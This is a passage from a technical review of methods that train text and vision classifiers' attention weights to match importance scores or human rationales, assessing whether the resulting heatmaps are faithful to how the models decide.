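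*CXPlain* keeps this advantage without using attention. It trains a separate model to predict the importance scores, so the classifier it explains can have any design. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, adds that training several such explanation models on random resamples of the data makes it possible to estimate the uncertainty of each score from how much the models disagree. A separate explanation model seems preferable for someone who only wants an explanation, because the classifier doesn't have to lose accuracy to make its attention readable.

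In their review *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) credit the alignment loss with overcoming the limits of ordinary attention. However, they consider the link between prediction and explanation more opaque in the expert network than in two related designs, whose explanations are the coefficients that the model multiplies by its inputs. The expert network's prediction is also a weighted sum, but a hidden computation over all the features determines the weights.

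### How much noise each word can bear

Feng, Lin and Ma (2023), in *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification*, measure importance on the classifier itself. They first train it normally and freeze it. For each training text, they then add random noise to all the word vectors at once and search for the largest amount of noise that leaves the result almost unchanged. If σ_i is the standard deviation of the noise on word i, the search minimises

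‖h̃ − h‖² + ‖ỹ − y‖² − μ Σ_i ln σ_i,

where h is the hidden state used for classification, y is the prediction, and h̃ and ỹ are their noisy versions. A word that tolerates little noise counts as important. Its score is 1 − σ_i/σ_max, where σ_max is the largest σ in the text, and a softmax over the scores produces the target. The researchers then retrain the classifier with KL(Ω‖A) as the alignment loss, and can repeat the whole cycle.

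They prefer noise to masking because masked texts differ from the training data, which can inflate the scores of unimportant words. Noisy word vectors don't correspond to real words either, but small changes should stay closer to the training data. Because the search is designed to preserve the hidden state h as well as the prediction, a word can also score highly on their measure for changing h in ways that don't affect the decision.

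The target is also almost flat, which is a less obvious problem. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so after the softmax no word's target can be more than e ≈ 2.72 times another's. The most important word can get at most 0.13 in a 19-word sentence and at most 0.01 in a 280-word review. Even in "a dull film", "dull" could get at most 0.58, well below the 0.717 based on removal. A loss that pulls attention towards such a target mainly spreads attention out.

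On seven datasets, the method raised a recurrent classifier's average accuracy from 82.2% to 83.7% and BERT's from 91.7% to 92.6%. For BERT, Feng and colleagues averaged the attention over all heads and layers before comparing it with the target. Using gradients as the target raised the recurrent model's average to only 82.5%, and it lowered another attention model's accuracy on restaurant reviews from 79.9% to 76.9%.

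These gains show that the training helps the classifier, but not that its heatmaps are more faithful. The evidence about heatmaps is a few SST sentences in which the retrained model attends more to words such as "drowsy" and "but". Because the target is so flat, some of the gain may come from spreading attention rather than measuring importance. Training towards equal weights would have been a useful control.

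Feng and colleagues also found that the quality of the target depends on the model it is measured from. When they trained BERT on tiny samples of the data, the classifier was poor, so the target was meaningless and retraining helped little. The gains from retraining were largest with roughly 0.5 to 5% of the data and smaller with more.

### Erasing attention weights during training

In *Less is More*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2020) build their attention target by erasing attention weights. Their crude initial target favours words on a public list of sentiment words or, for newsgroup posts, words that a software tool recognises as names. After training the classifier towards this target, they erase the attention weight of one favoured word at a time in each training text and recompute the prediction. If the new prediction differs from the original by a total variation distance of less than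 0.3, they halve the word's score in the target for that text. They then retrain and repeat, for up to five rounds.

A softmax converts the marks into target weights proportional to exp(κ × mark). In most experiments κ starts at 3, so a listed word has e³ ≈ 20 times the target weight of an unlisted one. After each round, the method doubles κ to keep the target from flattening. A word whose mark has just halved keeps its 20-fold advantage over unlisted words, while a word that passed the test now has a 400-fold advantage. The procedure demotes a listed word only relative to other listed words, and it cannot identify important words missing from the list.

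The threshold is also strict. Erasing "dull" from "a dull film" changes the probability by 0.264, so even the word that plainly decides the prediction would not meet it.

The table shows the accuracy of a recurrent classifier with different starting targets, before and after the rounds of erasure.

| Starting target | Erasure rounds | SST | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attention) | no | 83.96 | 88.07 | 86.04 |
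| The model's own attention | no | 83.53 | 86.93 | 85.12 |
| The model's own attention | yes | 84.35 | 88.03 | 88.23 |
| Word list or names | no | 85.12 | 89.30 | 87.19 |
| Word list or names | yes | 85.72 | 90.10 | 89.13 |

Without the word list, erasure brings no clear improvement over ordinary attention on SST or IMDB. When the two are combined, the list accounts for about two-thirds of the gain on SST. Erasure contributes more than the list only on 20 Newsgroups, the smallest of the three training sets.

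When Choi and colleagues shuffled the resulting attention weights, predictions changed more often than in the other models, so the classifier depended more on where it attended. On IMDB, the KL divergence from an approximation of SHAP's importance scores to the attention weights fell from 52.6 with ordinary attention to 12.7 with the word list and 8.9 with erasure. Again, the word list accounted for most of the reduction. They report that the method's effect is weaker in long texts and in networks whose hidden states no longer identify the corresponding words.

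### Training a model to depend on its attention

An alignment loss asks attention to agree with importance. Moradi and colleagues take the opposite approach in their 2021 work on translation and train the model so that whatever it attends to becomes important. For each word ŷ that the model produces, they disturb the attention weights and add the penalty

log p(ŷ | disturbed attention),

which falls as the original word becomes less likely. They disturb the weights by setting the largest one to zero, making them all equal, or shuffling them. The method needs no target, so nobody has to estimate importance scores.

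Training with this penalty from the start failed because the model could not learn to abandon correct translations before it had learned to produce them. They therefore added the penalty to an already trained model and capped it for each word, so that training stops lowering the probability once it falls below about 0.08.

In Czech-to-English translation, the share of content words that changed under all three disturbances rose from 78% to 89%, and the share of function words such as "the" rose from 33% to 82%. The German results were similar. Translation quality did not suffer, and the BLEU score for Czech rose from 19.7 to 20.4. Training against one kind of disturbance also helped with the others. A model trained only against shuffled weights changed 97% of its function words when the weights were made equal, up from 48%.

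They also trained a model to concentrate its attention on fewer words. Its attention became more concentrated, but the model did not depend on it more, and for Czech content words its dependence fell from 78% to 73%. The models trained with the penalty had slightly more diffuse attention than before, so sharper heatmaps are evidently not more faithful.

The result for function words shows that this approach improves the explanation by changing the model to fit it. The original model could often produce these words without the highlighted source word, but after training, the output depends on the attention.

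A drop in the original word's probability still doesn't prove that the model attends to the right source word. Equal or shuffled weights produce unusual mixtures of hidden states, and a translation model could pass all three tests by learning to output a different word whenever it receives one. This fragility would carry over from one disturbance to another even if the model attended to the wrong source word.

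*Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis* (Rašajski, Makantasis and colleagues, 2026) applies a related loss to images of faces. The model makes one prediction with the learned attention weights and another with random ones, and is trained so that the difference between the two matches the true label. The loss is lower when random attention leads to an uninformative prediction. In five-fold cross-validation, adding the loss raised a combined score for three emotion-recognition tasks from 0.862 to 0.904 with one image encoder, and from 1.127 to 1.156 with another. The confidence intervals extend roughly 0.1 or more on either side, so both gains are uncertain. The experiments measure performance, not the quality of the heatmaps.

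### Rewarding attention for disruptive deletions

*Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (Liu, 2025) describes AttCal, the most recent method for text, which does not compute a separate score for every word. AttCal samples a few words using the attention weights as probabilities, deletes them and measures how far the text's embedding moves in a space trained for the task. Reinforcement learning then raises the attention on the words whose deletion moved the embedding furthest. Most of the language model stays frozen, and training updates 3.2% of RoBERTa's parameters.

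Liu describes the normalised deletion effects as the hidden target that the attention approaches. The objective does something else. If B_i is the effect of deleting word i, the expected reward is approximately

A_1B_1 + … + A_TB_T.

This is a weighted average, so it is highest when all the attention is on the word with the largest effect. In "a dull film", maximising it would give "dull" a weight of 1, whereas minimising KL(Ω‖A) would give it 0.717. Stopping the training early may hide this difference, but maximising the average could also cause the collapse that Schwab and colleagues were trying to prevent.

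AttCal also subtracts a penalty when a deletion increases the task loss, to keep the perturbations from damaging performance too much. This penalty works against the method's purpose, because Schwab and colleagues count a word as important when deleting it increases the error.

Accuracy improved for all seven large language models tested. For Llama 3 8B on SST, the paper's text reports a gain of 15.8%, but its table shows a rise from 75.2 to 84.0%, or 8.8 percentage points. The gain was smaller in a controlled comparison on RoBERTa, where AttCal raised accuracy on AG News from 83.1 to 84.8%. Deleting the same kind of words without updating the attention reached 83.3%, so most of this gain came from changing the attention. Accuracy also depended on the number of deleted words. With Qwen3-8B on AG News, it fell from 86.2% with three deletions to 81.3% with fifteen, below the original model's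 83.1%.

Liu also compared the three most attended words in 100 SST sentences with the three that annotators considered most important, and found much better agreement after training. This agreement makes the heatmaps more plausible, but the comparison doesn't test whether those words drive the predictions.

Liu's experiments also cast doubt on how well the older methods transfer. With RoBERTa, the erasure method of Choi and colleagues scored 85.1% on AG News and 85.3% on SST, while ordinary attention scored 91.9% and 90.4%. A poor reimplementation could explain such large drops, but they are consistent with what Wu, Liu and colleagues warn in *De-biased Attention Supervision for Text Classification with Causality*, that supervising attention can affect classification performance, especially in specialised fields.

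### Redundant evidence and negative scores

All these methods inherit the faults of their importance scores, and training can make the faults worse. If a word's importance score is too low, using it in an evaluation makes the result inaccurate, but using it in a training loss trains the model to ignore the word.

Redundancy can hide important parts of a text from leave-one-out scores. If a review has ten sentences with equal attention weights and each contributes −4 to the logit, all ten scores are zero, and normalising them means dividing zero by zero. If an eleventh sentence has a tiny effect, it receives the whole attention target.

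The expert network has the same weakness. Schwab and colleagues point out that when two features are useful only in combination, removing either one loses the entire gain, so both get equal credit. But if two features are copies of each other, removing either one loses nothing. Both targets are then zero, and the alignment loss pushes attention away from what may be the best evidence available. Liu acknowledges that deletions give a weak signal in highly redundant texts. Feng and colleagues' noise may handle redundancy better because it affects every word at once, so the search can't drown out both copies without changing the prediction.

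Negative scores cause a different problem. Suppose "a dull film" is a negative review and the classifier itself replaces the auxiliary predictors. Its cross-entropy error rises by 0.379 without "dull" but falls by 0.056 without "a" and by 0.065 without "film", because removing either of those words raises the predicted probability that the review is negative. Dividing by the sum gives targets of −0.22 for "a", 1.47 for "dull" and −0.25 for "film". These don't form a probability distribution, and the KL divergence is undefined because it would require the logarithm of a negative number.

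If the review is actually positive, "dull" increases the error by 0.971, while "a" and "film" reduce it by 0.357 and 0.428. The total reduction is negative, so dividing by it reverses every sign, and "dull", the most harmful word, gets a target of 5.2.

One can set negative scores to zero or take their absolute values, but either choice changes what the heatmap means. In the four-sentence review with two complaints, absolute changes in probability give "I saw it on Tuesday" a target of 0.24, even though it contributes nothing to the logit. Setting negative scores to zero gives each complaint a target of 0.5 and hides the evidence against the prediction. If every score is negative, this method leaves only zeros, which can't be normalised.

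### A target that moves

Changing the attention also changes the importance scores. If the weights in "a dull film" reach their target of 0.131, 0.717 and 0.152 while the contributions stay fixed, measuring the removal effects again gives a new target of 0.067, 0.871 and 0.062. If the weights move there, the next target for "dull" is 0.95. Each round reduces its own loss, but the weight on "dull" approaches 1. Matching a target that depends on the attention can thus produce the same collapse as having no alignment loss.

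Feng and colleagues freeze the model while measuring importance, so the target stays fixed during retraining but describes the model as it was before. They found that one round was usually enough and that further rounds eventually reduced accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting.

Schwab and colleagues instead update the target continually, since the auxiliary predictors train alongside the main network. This keeps the target current, but if the gradient of the alignment loss also flows through Ω, the network can lower the loss by changing its hidden states until the importance scores match its attention, instead of adjusting its attention to match the scores.

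### The cost of measuring importance

Leave-one-out scores require one extra run of the model per word. Measuring them once for the 25,000 training reviews in IMDB, at 280 words each, takes seven million runs, and a target that is updated during training needs several measurements. Choi and colleagues avoid most of this computation by reusing the hidden states, so that only the last step has to run again. The drawback is that the target then ranks hidden states instead of words.

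The expert network needs one auxiliary predictor per feature plus one that uses all the features, which makes 101 for the 100 genes. An exact calculation of Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, would need a predictor for every subset of features. The expert network suits a fixed list of genes much better than texts, whose words and lengths vary. Feng and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes on two graphics processors to find the noise levels for each of their smaller datasets, and had to use six processors for IMDB.

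### Matching the target by another route

Attention weights that perfectly match the measured importance may still have no effect on the prediction. In the version of "a dull film" where a recurrent encoder had mixed information across the words, any weights gave almost the same prediction. Training can therefore set the weights to exactly 0.131, 0.717 and 0.152, bringing the alignment loss to zero, while hardly changing the output. The heatmap then shows the importance of the words correctly, even though the encoder has determined the prediction before attention is applied.

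Even with separate experts, the importance of an expert's contribution can grow without a larger attention weight, because the expert can produce a larger contribution. Schwab and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that it can grow only through the weight. Pruthi and colleagues' models similarly gave small weights to word vectors of large magnitude, which offset the small weights.

Separate experts stop information from leaking through the contributions, but the weights can still carry the label, as Bai and colleagues found in text classifiers. Suppose that feature 3 alone determines the label, and that experts 1, 2 and 3 always contribute 100, −100 and 0. The gating networks can read feature 3, give its expert a weight of 0.98, and give the remaining 0.02 to expert 1 or expert 2 according to the label. The output is then 2 or −2, always with the correct sign. The target is 1 for feature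 3 and 0 for the others, so the alignment loss is only 0.02. The heatmap correctly identifies feature 3, but erasing its weight and rescaling the others would only make the prediction more extreme.

How to test attention trained to match importance depends on what people want from a heatmap. If they want to know which inputs the prediction depends on, attention can serve as a learned report, which can be tested by removing inputs from new examples and comparing the effects with the weights. If they take the weights to be part of the mechanism, the test has to be attention erasure. High accuracy and a close match to the target importance scores are not enough for either use. Training another copy of the model to match shuffled importance scores would also help, since Pruthi and colleagues' models often kept their accuracy while their attention followed a rule chosen to mislead. If the copy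 predicted as well as the original and matched its meaningless target as closely, the original match would be little evidence of how either model decides.

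## Training attention to match importance scores from outside the model

Importance scores can also come from a keyword algorithm, from people who mark the relevant words, or from another language model. The alignment loss works much as before. Scores measured on a model estimate, perhaps inaccurately, what that model depends on. External scores are instead set before training begins, are the same for every model trained on the text, and reflect a judgment about which words should matter.

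A close match with such a target is therefore very weak evidence of how a model decides. Suppose one classifier judges reviews by their adjectives and another by a stray punctuation mark. If both learn to put most of their attention on the adjectives, their heatmaps can be identical, but only the first classifier's heatmap is faithful. A separate test is needed to show whether the model came to rely on the words in the target, and many of the experiments below don't include one.

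### Keyword scores as the target

In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras take their target from TextRank, an algorithm that extracts keywords. They call the method SaLoss. TextRank treats a text as a network of words and parts of words, with a link between any two that occur within a window of four words. The score of item i depends on the scores of its neighbours:

σ_i = (1 − d) + d Σ_j σ_j / n_j,

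where the sum covers every item j with a link to i, n_j is the number of links that j has, and d is 0.85. The algorithm repeats this calculation ten times or until the scores settle, and the researchers then normalise the scores.

TextRank scores words without using the label or the model. In "a dull film", every word is linked to both of the others, so each gets a target weight of one third. In longer texts, a word that recurs in different places has more neighbours and scores higher. The target therefore gives more weight to words that are central to the text, whether or not they help to classify it.

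The researchers add λ KL(α‖σ) to the task loss, where α is the last-layer attention from the whole-text token, which they also used in their tests of ordinary models. The divergence stays finite because every item's TextRank score is at least 0.15 before normalisation. They set λ to 0.0001 for AG News and Evidence Inference and to 0.001 for the other three datasets. F1 stayed the same on SST, AG News and MultiRC, but fell from 0.82 to 0.80 on Evidence Inference and from 0.58 to 0.57 on SemEval.

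The table shows the average fraction of words removed before the decision flipped, first for the ordinary model and then for the model trained with SaLoss.

| Dataset | Attention | Attention × gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.57 → 0.48 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 0.63 → 0.61 |
| AG News | 0.43 → 0.53 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.57 |
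| Evidence Inference | 0.25 → 0.14 | 0.25 → 0.12 | 0.42 → 0.38 | 0.42 → 0.33 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 → 0.19 | 0.38 → 0.24 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.33 |
| SemEval | 0.43 → 0.39 | 0.48 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.51 | 0.50 → 0.45 |

The fraction fell in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception is attention on AG News, where it rose from 0.43 to 0.53. For attention on Evidence Inference, it fell from 0.25 to 0.14, or about 40 fewer tokens per text. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that SaLoss makes explanations more faithful in most cases.

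### More faithful, or easier to flip?

The gradient-based scores improved too, although the loss acts only on attention. Averaged over the five datasets, the fraction fell by 0.08 for attention and by 0.06 for Integrated Gradients. SaLoss may have made the models depend on fewer words, which every method could then find more easily. Or it may have made the predictions fragile, so that removing almost any words flips them sooner.

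Removing words in random order from the SaLoss models would help distinguish these possibilities, because a fragile model should change its prediction sooner under random removal too. An appendix lists random-order fractions above the SaLoss results, but all five are identical to those for the ordinary models, which suggests that the row was copied rather than measured again. If the numbers did come from the SaLoss models, they would be good evidence against fragility.

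The choice of λ adds to the doubt. Chrysostomou and Aletras tried three values and kept the model that needed the fewest removals on the development data, a criterion that selects fragile models as readily as faithfully explained ones.

The KL term is also tiny on Evidence Inference, where λ is 0.0001. KL(α‖σ) can't be much more than 8 for a text of a few hundred tokens, so the term adds less than 0.001 to the total loss. A term this small can still matter once the task loss is close to zero, but judging its effect would require knowing how much the flip fractions vary between random seeds without it.

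Some evidence suggests that the improvement is real. On the four datasets other than AG News, the fraction of the input that had to be removed to flip a decision fell by an average of 0.12 for attention, about twice as much as for the two scores based on input gradients. Two other training targets did not produce the same effect, so adding a loss on attention does not automatically make decisions easier to flip. One used TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in a text but rare elsewhere, and the other used χ² scores, which measure how strongly a word is associated with the labels. With the χ² target, flipping decisions by removing words in order of attention took more removals than in the ordinary model on three of the five datasets. On AG News the fraction was 0.67, no better than random order in the ordinary model.

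FRESH is less vulnerable to fragility because it trains a new classifier on the extracted words. In this test, Chrysostomou and Aletras also included a control, a SaLoss model whose target gives every word the same score. The table shows the new classifier's F1 when the extracted words are those with the most attention.

| Dataset | Share of words kept | Ordinary model | TextRank target | Equal target |
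|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SemEval | 20% | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

SaLoss improved the selection on SST and SemEval, and the control suggests that the TextRank scores caused the improvement. When the researchers extracted continuous passages instead of separate words, the gains shrank to 0.01, and on MultiRC the TextRank target did worse (0.67) than ordinary training (0.70) or the equal target (0.71). SaLoss can evidently move attention to more informative words, but it is still uncertain whether the classifier that produced the attention relies on them.

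### Words that people mark as reasons

Many datasets include rationales, the words that annotators marked as their reasons for choosing a label. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, used rationales to train a recurrent classifier that predicts how one party in a sentence relates to another. In "I respect my collaborator", the model receives "I" and "my collaborator" and should predict a positive relation, and the rationale is "respect".

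Their target spreads attention evenly over the rationale, or over the whole sentence if the two parties are unrelated. They minimise KL(Ω‖A), which allows the target to be zero outside the rationale. On sentences with a relation, accuracy rose from 80.4 to 88.7% on GFBF, a dataset about who helps or harms whom, and from 62.4 to 68.7% on MPQA, a dataset about opinions. Rationales for only 100 examples gave a gain of about 2.5 points.

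Zhong and colleagues measured plausibility and faithfulness separately. To test faithfulness, they masked one word at a time and found the word whose absence most reduced the model's confidence. They then recorded where that word ranked by attention weight.

On GFBF, this number fell from 8.5 to 2.0 when the prediction was correct and from 8.7 to 2.7 when it was wrong. Before the training, attention did worse than chance. For correct predictions, 78% of the attention was on words ranked above the most influential word, compared with 50% expected for a random ranking. After the training, this share was 10%.

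On MPQA, training made the heatmaps more plausible, but they were not faithful. Crowd workers preferred the trained heatmap in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 18.0%, with no preference in the rest. A reader checking the words in a trained heatmap from most to least attention would have to check an average of 17 to find the most influential one, and 69% of the attention was on words ranked above it.

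Zhong and colleagues suspect that the rationales on MPQA are too long. They average more than four words and include fillers such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over", whereas those on GFBF average fewer than two. A simpler explanation may be that when a sentence contains several clues, the model and the annotators can rely on different ones. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", a model can hardly predict the relation without using "hurt", and people mark the same word, so attention that matches the rationale also matches what the model uses.

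#### Converting annotations into targets

Converting annotations into a target requires choices that can affect the result. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) uses annotators' explanations for the labels of sentence pairs. If the annotator highlighted words, those words get a 1. If the annotator wrote an explanation, every word of the sentence pair that also occurs in the explanation gets a 1, except very common words. A word can therefore count as relevant just because the annotator repeated it.

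*HateXplain* (2020) introduced a hate speech dataset with human rationales. According to *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), the 2020 paper builds a target for attention by averaging the annotators' marks for each word and applying a softmax, but gives all words equal weight if the post is normal. According to *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the 2020 paper controls the sharpness of the softmax with a temperature and trains with the cross-entropy between the target and the attention. Because the target is fixed, this loss has the same gradient as KL(Ω‖A).

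A hateful post may use a slur that a normal post quotes in order to condemn it. Because the target weights for normal posts are equal, the loss favors concentrated attention in the hateful post and flat attention in the normal one, so the network has to tell the posts apart before it assigns the weights. The shape of the attention distribution then reveals the label, much like the shortcut that Bai and colleagues found, but here training rewards it. The target that Zhong and colleagues use for unrelated parties creates the same incentive.

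*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) objects that attention supervision usually assumes one correct label and one rationale decided by majority vote, although people can reasonably disagree about hate speech. Their disagreement also shows that a rationale may not describe how a model decides, because if two annotators mark different words for the same post, at most one of the rationales can match the words that a given classifier used.

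### Changing the heatmap without changing the model's reasons

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) give the most direct evidence that matching a rationale is not enough to make a model rely on the marked words, in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained a Transformer on SST while guiding one kind of importance score towards human rationales, then checked whether other kinds of score had changed. If the model had come to rely on the marked words, several methods should detect it.

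They guided the top layer's attention or attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers. They also guided input × gradient. In joint training, they added the usual weighted penalty to the task loss. In constrained training, they required the penalty to be close to the lowest value they could reach by training on the penalty alone.

The table shows how well each score picks out the marked words on the SST development set, measured by area under the ROC curve and averaged over 15 random seeds. The area is the percentage chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would score about 50. ALTI and DecompX trace how information from each word mixes through all the layers.

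| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Top-layer attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Top-layer attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |

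Guiding the top layer's attention made the heatmap look much more like a human's, but the other scores changed little, apart from a modest rise in ALTI. Attention in the lower layers also changed little. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model "hacks" the loss, since it can use the unmarked words in its lower layers, where the loss does not apply, and rearrange only the top layer's attention.

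Rollout is harder to satisfy in this way because it depends on every layer. In joint training, the rollout penalty mostly stayed high. When the constraint forced it down, every score shifted towards the marked words. The constraint guaranteed a match with the rollout target, but the shift in the scores that training did not target is good evidence that the model had come to rely more on those words.

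This greater reliance came with a drop in F1, from 94.4 to 91.1 on the SST test set and from 90.1 to 88.1 on average over four unfamiliar review datasets. Joint training on the top layer's attention raised that average to 91.0, partly because fewer training runs produced poor models, but it barely changed which words the classifier relied on. Better performance on new data therefore doesn't show that the guided heatmap has become faithful.

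The study covers one Transformer and one task, and none of its importance scores is ground truth. It still gives reason for caution about SaLoss, which also guides only the last layer. Unlike in this study, however, the gradient-based scores in the SaLoss results did change in the removal tests. SaLoss may have altered more of the model's computation, but fragile predictions would have produced the same change.

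### Labels for the causes in a problem

Some recent work trains large language models so that their attention follows causal relations in the subject matter. These relations are different from causal importance, which is an input's effect on the model's prediction. For example, smoking causes cancer whether or not a model uses smoking in its prediction.

In *CAT*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) test their method, Causal Attention Tuning, on an artificial task in which a language model predicts a person's cancer risk from eight attributes. Smoking, weight and exercise determine the answer. In the training data, yellow fingers, clothing size and hormones are proportional to those three, so a model can use them instead. The last two attributes are irrelevant. One test set breaks the proportional link by giving the misleading attributes random values.

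For real tasks, people write a few example annotations and an assistant language model labels the rest. In a problem about someone who has 2 bottle caps and buys 41 more, for example, the labels link the answer to "2 bottle caps" and "41 more". The method then averages the attention weights over all heads and layers. For each labelled position i, let C_i be the average weight on its causes and N_i the average weight on the other tokens. The loss is

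Σ_i max(0, ρ − C_i / N_i),

so it sets a minimum ratio ρ and stops acting once the attention reaches it. Unlike a KL divergence, it does not prescribe how to divide attention among the causes.

The researchers mostly set ρ between 0.05 and 0.35, which is low. If 4 of 20 tokens are causes and ρ is 0.3, the loss is already zero when those four tokens share 7% of the attention. The loss can still have an effect when there is an attention sink. If the first token takes 80% of the attention and the other 19 share the rest equally, the ratio is about 0.18, which is below ρ, so the loss pushes attention towards the causes. But a loss of zero does not mean that a heatmap would highlight the causes.

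In the most striking result, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 800 examples, from 64.5% to 90.5% on the test with random values. But the 64.5% from ordinary training looks like an unlucky run, because ordinary training reached 86.3% with 400 examples and 88.3% with 1,600. At those two sizes, the method added 2.8 points and 1 point. Han and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so they can't tell how much results vary between seeds. On a harder version of the task, the method raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 25.4% to 55.9%. The average gain on tests of mathematics and reasoning was 1.56 points.

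Because the test with random values changes the inputs, a model that does better on it must depend less on the misleading attributes, at least for the cases it now gets right. The experiment supports a claim about robustness, but it does not test whether the attention weights are faithful, because it does not compare the attention on each attribute with the effect of changing that attribute.

#### Weighting attention by value vectors

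Several of the same researchers later applied a similar loss to a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. To stop attention sinks from distorting the comparison, *C2DLM* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each attention weight by the length of a value vector before computing the loss, citing Kobayashi and colleagues. As printed, however, the formula uses the value vector of the attending token, which would scale all of a head's weights from that token equally. Correcting for a sink requires the value vector of the token that receives the attention.

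A stronger language model divides the relations between concepts into causal links, neutral ones and links that run against the causal order. Let B₁ and B₀ be the average weighted attention for the causal and neutral links. As long as B₁/B₀ is below a threshold, the loss includes the term

−B₁ / (B₁ + B₀),

which rewards a larger share for the causal links. The threshold is 3 or 5, far stricter than in the earlier method. A further penalty, proportional to the square of the weighted attention, discourages links in the wrong direction.

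The method raised accuracy on small Sudoku grids from 77.1 to 87.9% with 200 training puzzles, but by only 0.8 points with 5,000. The average across six tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 61.0 to 62.3%.

On three of the six tests, the full method averaged 65.9% accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning 64.0%, and a version that guided raw attention weights without the value vectors 61.3%. Guiding the raw weights was thus worse than leaving them alone, though a ten-point drop on one test, SAT, accounts for most of the difference from the full method. This fits the finding that raw weights misrepresent how much a token contributes. But these figures measure only accuracy, and Han and colleagues offer only visualizations as evidence that the trained attention reflects the basis for the model's decisions.

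### Looking for evidence beyond the guided weights

One alternative is to supervise a score that depends on the network's output. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains a small Transformer to match its Integrated Gradients to an external target, without constraining its attention. Much of the target comes from a larger language model. The researchers mask random sets of words, record how the larger model's probability for the correct label changes, and use these changes to fit a score to each word. They combine these scores with two other sets to form the target, then penalise the squared difference between the target and the small model's Integrated Gradients.

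Two networks that compute the same function have the same Integrated Gradients, so a model can't satisfy this loss just by rearranging attention inside the network. It could still change its responses to the unnatural inputs on the path from a blank text to the real one. On a dataset of banking questions, comprehensiveness rose from 56.7 to 68.2% of the original confidence, sufficiency improved from 35.9 to 24.0%, and accuracy rose from 92.6 to 93.5%. These removal tests are some evidence of faithfulness because the loss did not optimise them directly, but, like the tests of SaLoss, they lack a random-order control.

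Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, check what an image model has learned without using importance scores. They argue that adding an explanation loss often does no better than ordinary training, because its gradient can oppose that of the task loss and because the scores it uses poorly reflect the model's behaviour. Their method alternates between training the model on the labels and training it to extract similar features from the whole image and from the region that an expert highlighted.

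To test whether models had learned the highlighted rule, researchers trained them to tell whether a triangle points up or down, then showed them pentagons cut from the middle of triangles, where the same rule applies. After training on 50 triangles, models averaged 71.3% accuracy on the pentagons with ordinary training, 59.6% with an earlier method that penalises gradients, and 83.3% with the alternating method.

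A similar test for text could place the marked words in new sentences that contain none of the other usual clues. This would show whether a classifier had learned to use those words. One would still have to compare its attention weights with the effects of removing words to find out whether the weights reflect that use.

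## Changing the encoder or the attention function

An alignment loss trains a classifier's attention weights to match an importance target. Some researchers instead try to remove the causes of misleading weights, such as an encoder that gives every position nearly the same hidden state. Their methods don't need an importance target, so errors in one can't affect them, but researchers still need to test whether the resulting heatmaps are faithful.

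### Keeping hidden states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues reduce conicity, the average cosine between a text's hidden states and their mean, in two ways. Their diversity LSTM adds λ times the conicity to the task loss, with λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Their orthogonal LSTM changes the recurrent cell itself. If ĥ_t is the cell's usual output and g_t is the sum of the earlier hidden states, the new hidden state is

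h_t = ĥ_t − (ĥ_t · g_t) / (g_t · g_t) × g_t,

which is always perpendicular to g_t.

The table compares the ordinary LSTM with the diversity LSTM. It also gives the accuracy of a network that processes each word separately before applying attention. The last column is the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradient scores.

| Dataset | Conicity | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, diversity | Accuracy, separate words | Correlation with gradients |
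|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 → 0.20 | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| IMDB | 0.69 → 0.08 | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.29 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Amazon | 0.50 → 0.05 | 93.73 | 92.90 | 87.88 | 0.43 → 0.77 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 → 0.08 | 92.31 | 91.99 | 85.39 | 0.65 → 0.76 |
| SNLI | 0.56 → 0.12 | 78.23 | 76.96 | 75.35 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| CNN | 0.45 → 0.06 | 63.07 | 58.19 | 37.40 | 0.58 → 0.75 |

The loss of almost five points on CNN is the largest on any of the paper's datasets. On SST and IMDB, the diversity LSTM does about as well as the network that reads words separately, so its attention may be clearer there partly because it no longer uses context. That can't be the whole explanation, because on Amazon and the diabetes notes it keeps most of the advantage of a recurrent encoder, and its attention still agrees better with gradients. SNLI is the only dataset where this agreement gets worse.

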